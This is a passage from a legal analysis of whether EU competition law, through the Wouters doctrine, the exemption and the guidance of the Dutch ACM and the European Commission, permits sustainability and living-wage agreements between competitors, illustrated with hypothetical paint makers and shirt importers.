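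It is still unclear whether *Wouters* covers competitors who agree among themselves without an association. The Court's general formula mentions agreements between undertakings, which suggests that it does, but every case in which the Court has applied the test has involved an association. Scholars also disagree about the Super League judgment. The post on the scope of the exception reads it as limiting *Wouters* to bodies that regulate a profession or a sport, which would exclude sustainability standards. Monti replies that the Court mentioned such bodies only "in particular". Monti's reading is more convincing, because those words normally introduce examples and the Court did not repeat them when it restated the test in 2026.

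The doubt may matter little in practice, because paint makers usually have a trade association and can adopt their commitment through it. But doing so will not protect them if they have agreed on things the law does not let them agree on.

### Road safety and the price of haulage

In *API* (2014), the Court considered an Italian law that barred road hauliers from charging less than minimum operating costs. A body made up mostly of representatives of hauliers and their customers calculated those costs. Italy defended the system as a safety measure. A haulier who is paid too little may save money on brakes and tyres, or keep drivers at the wheel for too long.

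The Court applied the *Wouters* test and rejected the defence. Road safety could be a legitimate aim, but the Italian law referred to it only in general terms and did not establish a link between the minimum costs and safer roads. Hauliers had no opportunity to show that they could operate safely at lower prices. Existing rules on driving time, rest periods and vehicle condition were also more effective and restricted competition less.

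The hauliers in *API* lost because of the means they used. Prices affect safety indirectly, through what hauliers choose to do with the money. Opponents of relying on *Wouters* reasonably read *API* as a warning that a good cause does not excuse a price floor, but the paint makers' agreement to stop using a solvent would act directly on the pollution. *API* also limits agreements on problems that legislation already covers. If existing rules on river pollution work just as well, the paint makers' agreement is unnecessary.

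Today the hauliers would probably lose before anyone discussed safety, because the Court has since closed the route to price fixing.

### Restrictions by object

On 21 December 2023 the Court decided the Super League case and two other sports cases, *International Skating Union* and *Royal Antwerp*. Under these judgments, a sustainability agreement that restricts competition by object can no longer benefit from *Wouters*. It can be lawful only if it meets all four conditions of the exemption, including the fair share for consumers.

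This rules out some of the agreements that most need the Wouters route, those that leave buyers worse off and so cannot rely on the exemption. The Dutch electricity producers, for example, planned to close five power stations, and the Court counts limits on production capacity among the most harmful kinds of agreement. The washing machine agreement was also a restriction by object, but it could rely on the exemption because its buyers gained overall.

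It is harder to say whether the paint makers' agreement would restrict competition by object. It would not set prices or quantities, but neither did the washing machine makers' agreement. The washing machine decision is more than 25 years old, however, and the Court now reads "object" strictly. In *Tondela* it held that a short look at the context is enough for cartels, while other agreements between competitors require a closer examination and restrict competition by object only if their rationale is obviously anticompetitive. A ban on one ingredient that leaves paint makers free to compete on everything else might well not meet that test.

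Several scholars think the Court made a mistake in 2023. Monti calls the new limit illogical, since judges must examine an agreement's context, including any public aim, before deciding whether it restricts competition by object. Monti points to an earlier case in which a Portuguese accountants' body had reserved for itself part of the market for compulsory training. The Court considered the body's public-interest argument but rejected it because milder measures were available. In *API*, too, the Court had applied the test to a measure with the "object or effect" of restricting competition.

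The Court has nevertheless kept to its position. *Em akaunt* (2024), decided five weeks after the three judgments, concerned minimum fees set by a Bulgarian lawyers' association. The Court refused to apply *Wouters* to price fixing and said it had never suggested otherwise in an earlier ruling on the same fees. Steve Weatherill, commenting on the Wolters Kluwer post about the exception's scope, called this "a shameless re-writing of the earlier judgment" and saw a new scepticism towards private regulators. In October 2024, in the case of the footballer Lassana Diarra, the Court found parts of FIFA's transfer rules incompatible with EU law, as reported in Agence Europe's *Certain FIFA rules on transfer of professional football players*. The Court held that a restriction by object does too much harm for a public aim to justify it. It repeated the rule in *Tondela* and *ROGON*, so companies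 now have to plan around it.

The Court did give the Portuguese clubs some help on whether their agreement restricted competition by object. Agreements not to hire one another's workers normally do, and the Court said that this one did too unless a specific examination of its content, aims and context showed otherwise. But the agreement may have protected competition by preventing rich clubs from buying their rivals' players before the interrupted season was over, and the Court told the Portuguese judges to take this into account. The Court's press release on the no-poach agreement (2026) accordingly described it as potentially compatible with EU law.

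Companies with an environmental aim will find it hard to use the same argument. The Court called the clubs' situation "fundamentally different" from one in which an anticompetitive agreement also pursues an aim that is legitimate but neutral for competition. Cleaner rivers are such an aim. They can justify a restriction by effect under *Wouters*, but they do not turn a restriction by object into a restriction by effect. To use the clubs' argument, paint makers would have to show that their agreement improves competition itself, for example because a common definition of "solvent-free" lets buyers compare brands.

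*Tondela* also settles who bears the burden of proof under *Wouters*, which the 2003 regulation had left open. Whoever relies on the test must show, with convincing arguments and evidence, that the agreement meets all the test's conditions. Companies therefore bear the burden of proof just as they would under Article 101(3), but they have less to prove because they need not show that buyers received a fair share of the benefits.

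The test has also become stricter. In 2002 the Court largely deferred to the Dutch Bar on whether its rule was necessary. In 2026 it asked whether any less restrictive measure would be equally effective, and then whether the measure harms competition out of proportion to its aim, in particular by eliminating all competition. The second question brings back some of the weighing of harm against benefit that the Court had avoided in *Wouters*.

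### A living wage for garment workers

Suppose ten European importers buy shirts from the same factories abroad, each taking a tenth of the output. A worker earns €120 a month but needs €200 to support a family. Each worker makes 400 shirts a month, so raising the wage to €200 adds 20 cents (€80 ÷ 400) to the cost of a shirt. Through their trade association, the importers agree to buy only from factories that pay at least €200. Each importer still negotiates its own prices with the factories and sets its own prices in the shops.

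The outcome depends almost entirely on whether this is a restriction by object. A contributor to a Competition Policy International (2020) collection wrote that companies hold back from living-wage initiatives for fear of "falling straight into the object box". That fear has grounds, because Article 101 lists the fixing of purchase prices as well as selling prices. In *Tondela* the Court repeated that companies can restrict competition by object when they jointly fix what they pay for inputs, and it described salaries as the purchase price of labour. An opponent would argue that the importers have done the same by setting a minimum for one of the main costs of a shirt.

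Supporters would answer that the importers buy shirts and do not employ anyone in the factories. They would also say that the importers have not agreed on a price for shirts, and that the factories can still compete through better machines, cheaper cloth or lower profits. This argument has some force, but it depends on how the agreement is drafted. If the importers agreed to pay each factory 20 cents more per shirt, or to add 20 cents to the shop price, they would be fixing prices and could not use *Wouters*, however good their intentions. Supporters might add that a cartel of buyers normally pushes payments down, while this agreement pushes wages up. That argument is weaker, because competitors who agree to raise a price are still fixing it.

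No authority has said clearly when companies can rely on *Wouters*. Alec Burnside of the law firm Dechert asked the Commission to say when *Wouters* or the rules on ancillary restraints would cover agreements on minimum wage standards, and complained that competition authorities seemed unwilling to go that far.

If the agreement is at most a restriction by effect, the next question is its aim. Few people would deny that a wage that can support a family serves the public interest, but this aim has a weaker basis in the Treaties than environmental protection. Article 9 covers social protection, but Monti points out that it only requires the EU to take such goals into account, while Article 11 requires the EU to integrate environmental protection into its policies. An opponent could add that the workers live outside the EU. The importers cannot rely on *Albany* instead, because they do not employ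 the workers and have not bargained with them.

The importers must then show that the money reaches the workers. After *API*, a general reference to poverty will not be enough. They would need evidence from payslips and inspections, and would have to address the concern that factories will employ fewer people at the higher wage.

The importers have a good argument on necessity. The same workers sew shirts for all ten of them. An importer acting alone would have to pay €2 more a shirt, instead of 20 cents, to give every worker the full €80, because it buys only a tenth of the shirts. If it paid only 20 cents more, each worker would receive an extra €8 a month. An opponent could reply that the importer might find a factory that works only for it, or sell shirts with a living-wage label and let shoppers choose. These measures would restrict competition less but help fewer workers, and the Court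 requires a less restrictive alternative to be equally effective.

Loozen would answer that a government can raise the minimum wage. But if the mere possibility of a law counted as a milder measure, hardly any private agreement could pass the test. In *API* the Court pointed to rules that were already in force. In a student thesis, Elshof argues that once EU law obliges large companies to deal with harm in their supply chains, joint purchasing agreements made for this purpose can fall outside Article 101(1) on the same grounds as in *Wouters*.

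The final question is whether the harm is disproportionate. Shoppers pay 20 cents more, and the importers still compete on price, design and quality. Opponents would object that the importers no longer compete over how little they can pay for labour, or over who treats workers best. The loss of competition over treating workers best is real, though an importer may still go above the minimum. The Court is chiefly concerned about agreements that eliminate all competition, which this one is far from doing.

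The surrounding clauses need as much care as the wage itself. In *ROGON* the Court held that judges must examine separately each set of provisions that has its own aim or effect, so the wage clause would not protect the importers if they also exchanged the prices they pay for shirts. They also could not write the rules in their own favour. One week after *ROGON*, the Court ruled on FIFA's worldwide rules for agents in *RRC Sports*. Skadden's *European Court of Justice Marks Pathway for Sports Associations' Governance of Ancillary* (2026) notes that the Court applied the findings of the 2023 judgments. The Court left most of the rules, including a cap on agents' pay, for a German court to assess. But one rule prevented agents from approaching players under an exclusive contract until the contract's last two months, while the existing agent could renegotiate at any time. According to the Court's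 press release on FIFA's agent rules (2026), this rule appears to be incompatible with the ban in any event. Importers who exempted their own existing suppliers from the wage standard would invite the same objection.

Under the exemption, by contrast, the importers would have little chance. Shoppers pay 20 cents more for each of 400 shirts, and the worker receives the resulting €80. This transfer creates no surplus from which to compensate the shoppers, so the agreement could qualify only if they valued the workers' higher wages at 20 cents a shirt or more. A cleaner production method may prevent pollution damage worth more than the method costs, but the benefit of a living wage lies in who receives the money. The importers therefore have even more reason than the paint makers to want *Wouters* to apply, and to worry that a court will call their agreement price fixing.

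## What position did the Dutch competition authority take?

ACM, the most permissive competition authority in this debate, left open whether *Wouters* applies to sustainability agreements. It relied instead on the exemption and read the fair share condition more generously than the Commission did. This reading helped companies whose agreements benefit people other than their customers, but only where the benefit was environmental and contributed to an official standard or policy goal.

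ACM published the first draft of its guidelines on sustainability agreements in July 2020. The draft did not mention *Wouters*. ACM received 27 responses, most of them favourable, from large international companies, campaign groups, law firms, economists and other competition authorities. Respondents suggested *Wouters* as a suitable, or even better, way to clear agreements with a legitimate aim. ACM replied in its *Accompanying memo to the second draft version of the Guidelines* (January 2021) that it had considered the doctrine but found it too undeveloped to comment on.

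The second draft, ACM's *Guidelines Sustainability agreements*, discusses the doctrine in only one of its 79 paragraphs. ACM "does not rule out" that the doctrine covers sustainability agreements, but calls it "insufficiently clear" on this point. ACM adds that the exemption is particularly suitable for weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm in a structured way.

The doctrine was unclear in 2021, five years before the Court ruled on public mandates and the burden of proof. But ACM was willing to take a position on unclear law elsewhere in the same draft, where it openly departed from the Commission's view of the fair share. Its preference for a structured comparison, which it had already used for coal and chicken, probably mattered more than the legal uncertainty.

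### Environmental-damage agreements

For most agreements, ACM kept to the Commission's principle that buyers as a group must end up no worse off. It made an exception for what it called environmental-damage agreements. These reduce environmental damage that comes from making or using a product and is not reflected in its price. Economists call such damage a negative externality. Because polluters do not pay for the clean air and water they use, they use too much of both. ACM reasoned that companies create an efficiency gain when they work together to reduce this waste, and the exemption is meant for agreements that create such gains.

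Buyers then need not receive full compensation if the agreement also efficiently helps to meet an international or national standard, or a concrete policy goal such as cutting Dutch emissions by a certain year. ACM thought this could be fair because the buyers' demand creates the problem and they enjoy the cleaner environment as much as everyone else.

In one of ACM's hypothetical examples, five manufacturers of a semi-finished product agree to make their production carbon-neutral within five years. Prices rise by an estimated 7%, and buyers of the end product make up 30% of the Dutch population. Their share of the environmental benefit does not offset the higher price, so on a strict reading the agreement fails. ACM counts the benefit to Dutch society as a whole, which does offset the higher price, so the agreement qualifies.

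This would also help the paint makers. If cutting the solvent helps to meet an official target for clean rivers, ACM would compare the extra €3 a tin with the full €6 of benefit to buyers and people along the rivers. It would not matter that buyers are still €2 worse off. In one respect this is better for companies than *Wouters*, because even restrictions by object can in principle qualify for the exemption.

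After the coal opinion, ACM's Henk Don said that weighing buyers' losses against other people's gains was a political decision. ACM insisted on a target to answer that objection. If buyers lose out, ACM wrote, an act of the government or parliament has legitimised their loss. A target also helps to put a value on the benefit, because economists can work out the cost of reaching it.

This answer is only partly satisfactory. A parliament that sets a national emissions target has not decided that people who buy paint should pay for meeting it. The requirement also means that the exception doesn't help companies that find official policy too weak. If the paint makers want cleaner rivers than the policy demands, ACM applies the ordinary rule, and they must compensate their buyers in full.

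Respondents to the first draft also asked why the environment should get better treatment than working conditions or animal welfare. ACM answered that agreements on those subjects do not reduce a negative externality or the waste of common resources, so the exception would not cover them even if there were a concrete policy goal. That answer is reasonable for a living wage, which mainly moves money from shoppers to workers, but less convincing for public health, which ACM also left out. Farmers who overuse antibiotics help breed resistant bacteria that can infect people who never eat meat, and the price of the meat does not include that harm.

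So the Chicken of Tomorrow would still have failed under the exception. ACM's draft contains a similar case, in which five slaughterhouses with 80% of Dutch pork sales agree on better living conditions for pigs. Pork becomes 10% more expensive at first and just under 5% more expensive after ten years. Consumers value the improvement at 3%, so the agreement fails. If an agreement had both environmental and other benefits, ACM would count the environmental benefits for everyone and the others for buyers only, which is roughly what its economists had done with the chickens.

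The coal plan would probably have failed under the new reading of the fair share too, because that reading does not remove the problem of the EU's emissions cap. The manufacturers in ACM's carbon-neutral example are outside the emissions trading system, so the cap does not cover them.

### Necessity, cost and fines

Economists who responded to the first draft thought that ACM assumed too readily that companies needed to act together. They warned that a lenient policy could backfire, since companies that agree on a standard have less reason to compete for customers who want something greener. ACM accepted part of this criticism. It wrote in the second draft that companies often make their production more sustainable on their own, and explained in its memo that an agreement is necessary only to the extent that it solves a market failure.

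The solution must also address the specific market failure. If shoppers would pay more for sustainable products but do not trust the labels, a joint certification scheme solves the problem, and companies do not need to agree to stop selling other products. ACM also dropped the term "first-mover disadvantage", which respondents had found unclear. Under the new wording, an agreement can be necessary if, for economic reasons, no single company can change its production to use resources more efficiently.

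Every restriction in the agreement must pass this test separately. Environmental-damage agreements also may not cost users more than an upcoming government measure with a similar aim. For example, if the state plans to clean the rivers in a way that would add €2 to the price of a tin of paint, an agreement between paint makers cannot add €3 for the same result.

If the last measures the state needs to reach its emissions target cost €100 a tonne, economists can value each tonne avoided at €100. An agreement that costs buyers €80 a tonne then has benefits that exceed its costs, and it is cheaper than what the state would otherwise do. ACM reasoned in much this way about the five manufacturers, and used the same prices to show both the fair share and the efficiency of the agreement. This simplifies the calculation, but it makes the result depend heavily on one estimate of what public policy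 costs.

Many companies would not have to calculate the benefits and harm of their agreement. ACM accepted a description in words if the companies together held no more than 30% of the market, because rivals would then force them to pass on the benefits. It also required no figures where the benefits were obviously greater than the harm. For agreements that do need a survey of buyers, such as the one on pork, ACM says in an endnote to the draft that what people actually buy is more reliable evidence than what they say they would pay. This addresses one of the main criticisms of the chicken study.

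ACM promised not to fine companies that got the assessment wrong but had acted in good faith. This covered companies that had published their agreement and followed the guidelines, or had discussed it with ACM well in advance without ACM seeing major risks. They would have to change the agreement quickly if ACM asked them to.

This promise removed only the risk of a fine from ACM. An agreement that breaks the ban is void even if nobody is fined, and customers who paid too much can sue for damages. ACM also could not make promises for the Commission or the courts. Respondents pointed out that companies operating in several countries would find it hard to benefit from guidelines that the Commission might not support. ACM maintained that it was interpreting EU law correctly, but it wanted a common European approach and never finalised the guidelines. It still used the draft to set its own enforcement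 priorities.

### Labour standards outside Europe

Paragraphs 27 to 29 of ACM's second draft deal with agreements whose sole purpose is to make companies, their suppliers or their distributors respect national or international standards when they do business outside Europe. Dutch companies had been signing covenants of this kind for some time, on subjects such as child labour, living wages and the right to join a union. ACM considered that a covenant falls outside the ban if it works out international standards that are sufficiently concrete and binding, and does not restrict competition unnecessarily.

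The draft illustrates this with a group of wood processors who hold 90% of the Dutch market. Under a covenant with the government, they want to prevent environmental damage and human-rights violations in Asia, Latin America and Africa by holding suppliers to the national laws there. ACM goes through their plans one by one:

| What the processors agree | ACM's view |
|---|---|
| Buy only from regions on a jointly managed "green list" | Outside the ban |
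| Pay 1.5% of turnover into a fund for enforcement | Outside the ban |
| Mark the products with a common label | Can fall outside the ban |
| Publish the names of their suppliers | Not necessary, and reveals sensitive information to competitors |
| Add a fixed surcharge to the selling price | Goes beyond what is necessary |

ACM lists these covenants among the agreements that do not restrict competition, but that description does not seem to fit the green list. Buyers with nine-tenths of the market agree not to buy from certain regions, so sellers there lose most of their Dutch customers. The list falls outside the ban because of its aim, combined with a check that it is necessary. People who buy wood need not get anything in return. This reasoning is very close to *Wouters*, which ACM had declined to interpret a few pages earlier.

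ACM could reply that no company is entitled to compete by selling illegally logged timber, so an agreement to stop such sales removes no competition that the law protects. This is a good argument, and it explains why the standard has to be binding. It also shows that the resemblance to *Wouters* is limited, because the Dutch Bar wrote its own rule, while the wood processors may only help to enforce rules made by others.

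How ACM treats the ten importers who want shirt factories to pay €200 a month instead of €120 depends on the existing standard. If €200 is already the legal minimum in the producing country and the factories ignore it, the importers can agree to buy only from factories that comply. If the legal minimum is €120, they need an international standard that requires more. ACM names living wages among the subjects of these covenants, but a treaty that calls for a decent wage without specifying an amount is hardly concrete. Where a covenant goes beyond the standard, or it is unclear how far the standard is binding under Dutch law, ACM assesses the covenant individually. If the agreement appreciably restricts competition, the importers must then rely on the exemption, which requires full compensation for shoppers.

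### A bill to make private plans into law

Companies whose plans fail all these tests can propose them to the legislature, because the Dutch Competition Act does not cover general rules that serve the public interest. In 2019 the Dutch cabinet submitted the Bill on Room for Sustainability Initiatives to make this easier.

Under the bill, anyone could ask the minister of economic affairs to make a sustainability initiative binding on a whole sector. The request would have to give reasons and describe how much support the initiative had among those who would have to comply with it or would otherwise be affected. The minister could ask ACM for advice on the consequences for the market, and would weigh these against the initiative's contribution to sustainable development. The bill covered electricity, buildings, industry, agriculture and land use, transport, sustainable energy, and animal health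 and welfare. The government could add other subjects.

The bill would have suited the cases that ACM had turned down. ACM noted that it was meant for initiatives that mainly benefit people other than the buyers, and the coal plan fits that description. A minister could also have considered whether voters wanted better lives for chickens, without asking what shoppers would pay. Companies would have proposed the measure, and a minister would have been politically accountable for it. Legally, this resembles the alternative that the Court described in *Wouters*, in which the state keeps the final decision and the rules count as its own.

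However, companies could not use the bill until parliament adopted it. Parliament had not done so by January 2021, and ACM warned that adoption was uncertain. Importers concerned about foreign workers would have had a further problem, because the bill's list of subjects did not include labour conditions.

### The policy rule of October 2023

In June 2023 the Commission published its Horizontal Guidelines, and in October ACM replaced its own draft guidelines with a short policy rule. According to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Sustainability and Competition* (2023), the rule is less than half as long as the drafts, and ACM no longer wanted to lead the debate. Staatscourant's *Beleidsregel mededinging en duurzaamheid 2016* (2016) contains a ministerial rule that told ACM how to apply the exemption, including by taking account of the ways companies could still compete apart from sustainability.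 The state secretary withdrew that rule in October 2023, in Staatscourant's *Beleidsregel van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2023).

ACM now follows the Commission's approach to sustainability agreements, but its policy rule adds two situations in which it will not take enforcement action if all the conditions are met. According to Conventus Law, the first is when companies agree to comply with a binding national or European rule that the authorities have not fully implemented or enforced, and the second is when they agree to achieve environmental goals even though consumers do not receive full compensation.

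Both ideas come from the earlier draft in some form, but their legal status has changed. In 2021 ACM said that an environmental-damage agreement could meet the conditions of the exemption and so be lawful. In 2023 it said only that it would not take action against such an agreement. Suppose a building firm sues the paint makers over the extra €3 a tin. Under the draft, the paint makers could at least have cited ACM's opinion that they had done nothing wrong. ACM's decision not to pursue them, by contrast, does not show whether they broke the law.

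### What ACM has allowed

Companies unsure about a plan can ask ACM for informal guidance, a letter giving its view without a binding decision. In 2022, still using the second draft, ACM looked favourably on an agreement between soft-drink suppliers to stop using plastic handles, and sent Shell and TotalEnergies a no-action letter about storing carbon dioxide under the North Sea. Conventus Law called the cases under the draft "not very spectacular or ground-breaking from a competition law perspective".

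A 2022 case stands out because ACM allowed competitors to jointly refuse to deal with suppliers, which normally carries a serious legal risk. Garden centres had agreed to temporarily refuse plants from growers who repeatedly used illegal pesticides. Like the wood processors, they were enforcing rules that already applied. In its *Impact assessment of sustainability initiative in garden retail sector*, published in February 2025, ACM concluded that the collaboration helps growers comply.

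The waste collectors who approached ACM in 2023 also built on existing law. According to ACM's *Letter in response to sustainability initiative of waste collectors stimulating recycling*, they wanted to agree to always offer new business clients a contract for at least two sorted kinds of waste, such as paper and food waste, if the client had at least 240 litres a week. Almost all businesses that hand over waste already had a statutory duty in this area. ACM was positive about the plan. The agreement covered what the collectors would offer, and clients would still have had reason to compare their prices.

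According to its list, ACM informally assessed eleven initiatives between October 2023 and July 2026, from recycling coffee capsules to building cleaner ships. Many of them hardly restricted competition. Brick makers may set up a joint deposit scheme for pallets, which ACM expected to save money without disadvantaging buyers. According to ACM's *Openbare versie informele beoordeling Branchevereniging Kringloop Nederland*, thrift stores may jointly negotiate contract terms such as liability and notice periods to strengthen their position against larger companies.

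ACM treated the covenants in the same way. In March 2025 it assessed an alliance of clothing, textile and shoe companies, trade associations and civil society groups that want better compliance with human rights, environmental goals and animal welfare in their supply chains. ACM concluded in its *Informele beoordeling Verbond voor duurzame kleding textiel schoenen* that the alliance is lawful because it does not appreciably restrict competition. ACM therefore did not have to decide whether a good aim can take an appreciable restriction outside the ban.

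Companies now draft their plans carefully, as the assessment of July 2026 shows. Many online clothing shops take back unwanted items for free, which leads to extra transport and packaging, and some of the clothes cannot be sold again. The trade association Thuiswinkel.org wanted to study what happens when shops charge for returns. A return fee is part of the price, so an agreement on its amount would be price fixing. To avoid this, each shop set its own fee, and the shops agreed only to leave their return policies unchanged long enough for the association to measure the effect. ACM saw no objection, because shops take part voluntarily, exchange no sensitive information and can change their policies afterwards. Each shop must decide alone how to use the results.

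ACM went considerably further in November 2026, when it allowed shrimp fishers to limit their catch. Nieuws.nl's *Garnalenvissers mogen afspraken maken tegen overbevissing* (2026) reports that a fishers' cooperative, the CVO, wants to adopt a rule from the MSC sustainable fishing label that would let it temporarily limit its members' fishing to protect the shrimp population. ACM considered this important for the fishing industry and other sea life, and found that the plan went no further than necessary. It also noted that the fishers make no agreement on prices, that some competition between them remains, and that each can choose whether to use the label.

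Under Article 101, *Wouters* could hardly have justified a joint limit on output. ACM could accept this limit because it applied the separate competition rules in EU fisheries law, which it had never before used for a sustainability agreement. Its reasons were still similar to those in *Wouters*. The agreement had a legitimate aim, contained no unnecessary restriction and left some competition. The reasons reported by Nieuws.nl do not include any compensation for people who will pay more for shrimp.

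## Why does the European Commission not apply Wouters to sustainability agreements?

The Commission has not given an express reason. Its *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023), the Horizontal Guidelines that ACM now follows, mention *Wouters* only in a footnote to their chapter on sustainability. The most plausible explanation is that the Commission wants lawmakers to decide who pays for public goals, and wants companies to compensate buyers whom they make pay for those goals. *Wouters* does not require that compensation. The guidelines offer companies several other ways to cooperate, which are enough for many agreements but seldom for one that raises prices and mainly benefits people who do not buy the product.

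### One sentence and a footnote

In paragraph 521 the Commission writes that agreements restricting competition cannot escape Article 101(1) "simply by referring to a sustainability objective". In the footnote, it first refers to the section on ancillary restraints and then acknowledges the *Wouters* test, but does not say whether sustainability can be a legitimate aim under that test.

The law firm Luther read this as a refusal to apply *Wouters*. Little, Berg and colleagues (2023) read it the same way in *The European Commission's new Guidelines on Sustainability Agreements*, writing that the Commission will not generally apply that case law to sustainability agreements.

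The wording itself does not rule out *Wouters*, because nobody who relies on the judgment claims that a good aim is enough. Companies must also prove that the restriction is inherent in the aim and proportionate to it. The draft of March 2022 came closer to ruling it out. According to *The European Commission’s Draft Guidelines on Sustainability Agreements*, by Little, Berg and colleagues, paragraph 548 of the draft said that agreements could not escape the ban "for the sole reason that they are necessary" to pursue a sustainability objective. Necessity is central to the *Wouters* test, so the draft contradicted the test almost directly.

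The softer wording will probably not help companies much when they deal with the Commission, because the chapter has no step at which *Wouters* could apply. If an agreement restricts competition, the next step is to apply the four conditions of the exemption. A national court can depart from this approach because the guidelines do not bind it. The guidelines also predate the judgments of December 2023 and 2026 that clarified the test.

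### Stated reasons and attributed reasons

In the Commission's view, legislation and other public policy should deal with pollution and similar harms first, and agreements between companies second. If a pollution standard, a tax or the emissions trading system already solves the problem, a further agreement may be unnecessary. This is a reason for caution about sustainability agreements in general, but it does not explain why companies with a necessary agreement should have to use the exemption when *Wouters* would also cover it.

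In *Competition Policy in Support of Europe’s Green Ambition* (2021), which was not an official position, Commission officials Badea, Bankov and colleagues wrote that the main response has to come from legislators, who are accountable to citizens for choices and trade-offs. They also defended full compensation for harmed buyers because it keeps competition law focused on consumer welfare. They did not mention *Wouters*.

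The brief by Badea and colleagues drew on about 200 responses to a consultation the Commission opened in September 2020. Some respondents wanted the exemption to count benefits to society as a whole. Consumer associations and some national authorities warned that this could weaken incentives to innovate and make enforcement less effective. Badea and colleagues also noted that companies struggled to give real examples of projects that competition law might hinder. If so, the Commission had little reason to open a new route for them.

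Commentators have suggested other reasons. Little and colleagues think *Wouters* was specific to the task that Dutch law had given the Bar, and they infer that the Commission does not want cooperation between companies to replace regulation. According to Macfarlanes' *Environmental sustainability and competition law in Europe*, competition authorities are unlikely to welcome the idea that a whole category of agreements falls outside their review.

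The point about Dutch law has been much weaker since July 2026, when the Court held in *ROGON* that a body needs no public mandate. Macfarlanes may be right about how authorities feel, but they could still review every agreement under *Wouters*, because companies must prove that they meet its conditions. Authorities would, however, lose the power to insist that buyers get something in return. The preference for legislation best explains the Commission's position. It matches what the Commission has written, and Don and Loozen made much the same argument about coal plants and animal welfare.

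Indifference to sustainability is unlikely to be the reason. Galli and Santoni cite a review by Iacovides and Stylianou of 4,048 decisions, opinions and speeches from 1960 to 2022. Where sustainability was relevant, 83% of the Commission's decisions endorsed it as a goal of competition law, compared with 29% of the Court's.

### Agreements outside the ban

Some sustainability agreements hardly affect competition, and the Commission places them outside Article 101(1). Competitors may agree on their internal conduct, such as removing single-use plastic from their offices or printing less. They may run a joint campaign about the environmental effects of what people buy, provided it does not advertise particular products. They may also share a database of suppliers that pay living wages or that pollute, provided no one is required to buy from the good suppliers or avoid the bad ones. Companies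 should not reveal who their own suppliers are.

Paragraph 528 covers agreements that can affect competition much more. Companies may agree to comply with precise requirements in a binding international treaty that a signatory state does not fully implement or enforce. The Commission's examples are bans on child labour, on logging certain tropical woods and on using certain pollutants. If compliance is the agreement's only aim, the companies may even agree to stop importing products that do not meet those requirements.

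The Commission added this paragraph after the 2022 consultation. Gassler (2023), in *The New Sustainability Chapter in the Horizontal Guidelines*, considers it wider than the similar rule in the ACM's second draft because it is not limited to business outside Europe.

The Commission presents these agreements as harmless to price, quantity and choice. That is hard to believe of an import ban, which can make wood scarcer and more expensive. As with ACM's green list, a better justification is that the companies are only enforcing a rule that states have already made. Paragraph 528 does not help the paint makers if no treaty bans their solvent, but if one does and a government ignores it, they can agree to give the solvent up even though this adds €3 to the price of a tin.

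The ten shirt importers cannot use paragraph 528 either, unless a treaty sets a precise wage. However, one of the Commission's hypothetical examples is encouraging for them. In it, companies that sell 85% of the clothing in the EU agree to buy only from producers that respect minimum wage levels, and textile workers' wages rise by 20% on average. Wages are about 30% of the local cost of producing a cotton shirt, so the factory price rises by at most 20% × 30% = 6%. The sellers add a margin of 200% to 300%, so the shop price is three to four times the factory price and rises by at most 1.5% to 2%. Surveys find no significant change in shop prices. The Commission concludes that Article 101(1) does not apply.

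The Commission evidently does not regard this wage floor as price fixing, which was the importers' main worry. If their shirts sell for €20, the extra 20 cents is only 1% of the price. But the Commission wrote the example before *Tondela*, in which the Court described salaries as the purchase price of labour, so a court might be stricter.

A sustainability aim can also affect whether an agreement counts as a restriction by object. If companies show that sustainability is the main object, and this raises reasonable doubt about how harmful the agreement is, the Commission will examine the agreement's effects. It will not do so if the aim disguises price fixing, market sharing or a limit on output or innovation. The Commission treats an agreement to develop technology no further than the legal minimum as a restriction by object, citing its *Car Emissions* decision of 2021. After *Tondela*, the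 Commission's approach may be too generous to companies whose aim, such as clean rivers, does not itself improve competition.

Companies can also rely on the ancillary restraints doctrine, but the Commission now applies it strictly. A restriction qualifies only if the wider cooperation would be impossible without it, not just harder or less profitable. If paint makers jointly research a replacement for the solvent, the doctrine would cover a clause essential to that research, but not a bare agreement to give up the solvent.

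The Commission says that companies remain subject to Article 101 even if public authorities encourage their agreement, and that they escape liability only if the authorities require the agreement or reinforce its effect.

### The soft safe harbour

Many sustainability agreements set a standard for products or for how companies make them. Under the soft safe harbour, such a standard is unlikely to restrict competition appreciably if it meets six conditions:

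1. The procedure for developing it is transparent and open to all interested competitors.
2. Companies that do not want to take part have no direct or indirect obligation to comply.
3. Participants may bind themselves to the standard but remain free to go beyond it.
4. They exchange no commercially sensitive information that the standard does not require.
5. Everyone has effective and non-discriminatory access to the result, including companies that join later.
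6. Either the standard causes no significant rise in price or fall in quality, or the participants together hold no more than 20% of any market it affects.

The 2022 draft had seven conditions and no market share alternative. It also required a system to monitor compliance, which the Commission now only recommends. As Gassler explains, the 20% market share limit refers to everything the participants sell in the market, including products that the standard does not cover.

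In one of the Commission's examples, all the makers of breakfast cereal agree to reduce excess packaging from about 15% to at most 3%. This cuts the cost of packaging by about 10%, and since packaging is 6% of the wholesale price, cereal becomes roughly 0.5% cheaper. The agreement qualifies even though it covers the whole market. A fair-trade label for tropical fruit also qualifies, although the fruit costs more, because the traders hold between 12% and 20% of each market and can still sell fruit without the label.

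The paint makers would find this harder. An extra €3 on a €30 tin is a 10% increase. That is probably significant, but Little and colleagues point out that the Commission does not define "significant", although several business organisations had asked it to. The paint makers could keep their combined share below 20%, but then the agreement might achieve little. In discussing collective benefits, the Commission itself notes that if only two of ten washing machine makers abandon their more polluting models, buyers can switch to the other eight. The safe harbour therefore works well for labels and cheap improvements, but badly for a costly change that helps only if nearly everyone makes it.

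Agreements that limit the participants' output cannot use the safe harbour. The boundary is unclear, because the Commission also says that competitors may use standards to phase out plastics, oil or coal, and a company that phases out a product makes less of it. Presumably a rule about the ingredients of paint is a standard, whereas a cap on the number of tins of paint produced is a limit on output. The plan to close five Dutch coal plants had features of both.

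An agreement outside the safe harbour is not automatically suspect, but the companies must assess its effects individually. They may find that rival labels or products still provide enough competition.

### Three kinds of benefit

If an agreement does restrict competition, the companies need the exemption. The Commission has kept its rule that buyers as a group must end up no worse off, but it lets companies combine three kinds of benefit:

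- Individual use value, which buyers get from the product itself. Vegetables grown with organic fertiliser may taste better, and concentrated detergent in small bottles may cost less.
- Individual non-use value, an indirect benefit that buyers get from knowing that a product does less harm to others. Some people will pay more for a washing liquid because it pollutes less water.
- Collective benefits, which reach a wider group whether or not buyers care about them, such as cleaner air from less polluting fuel.

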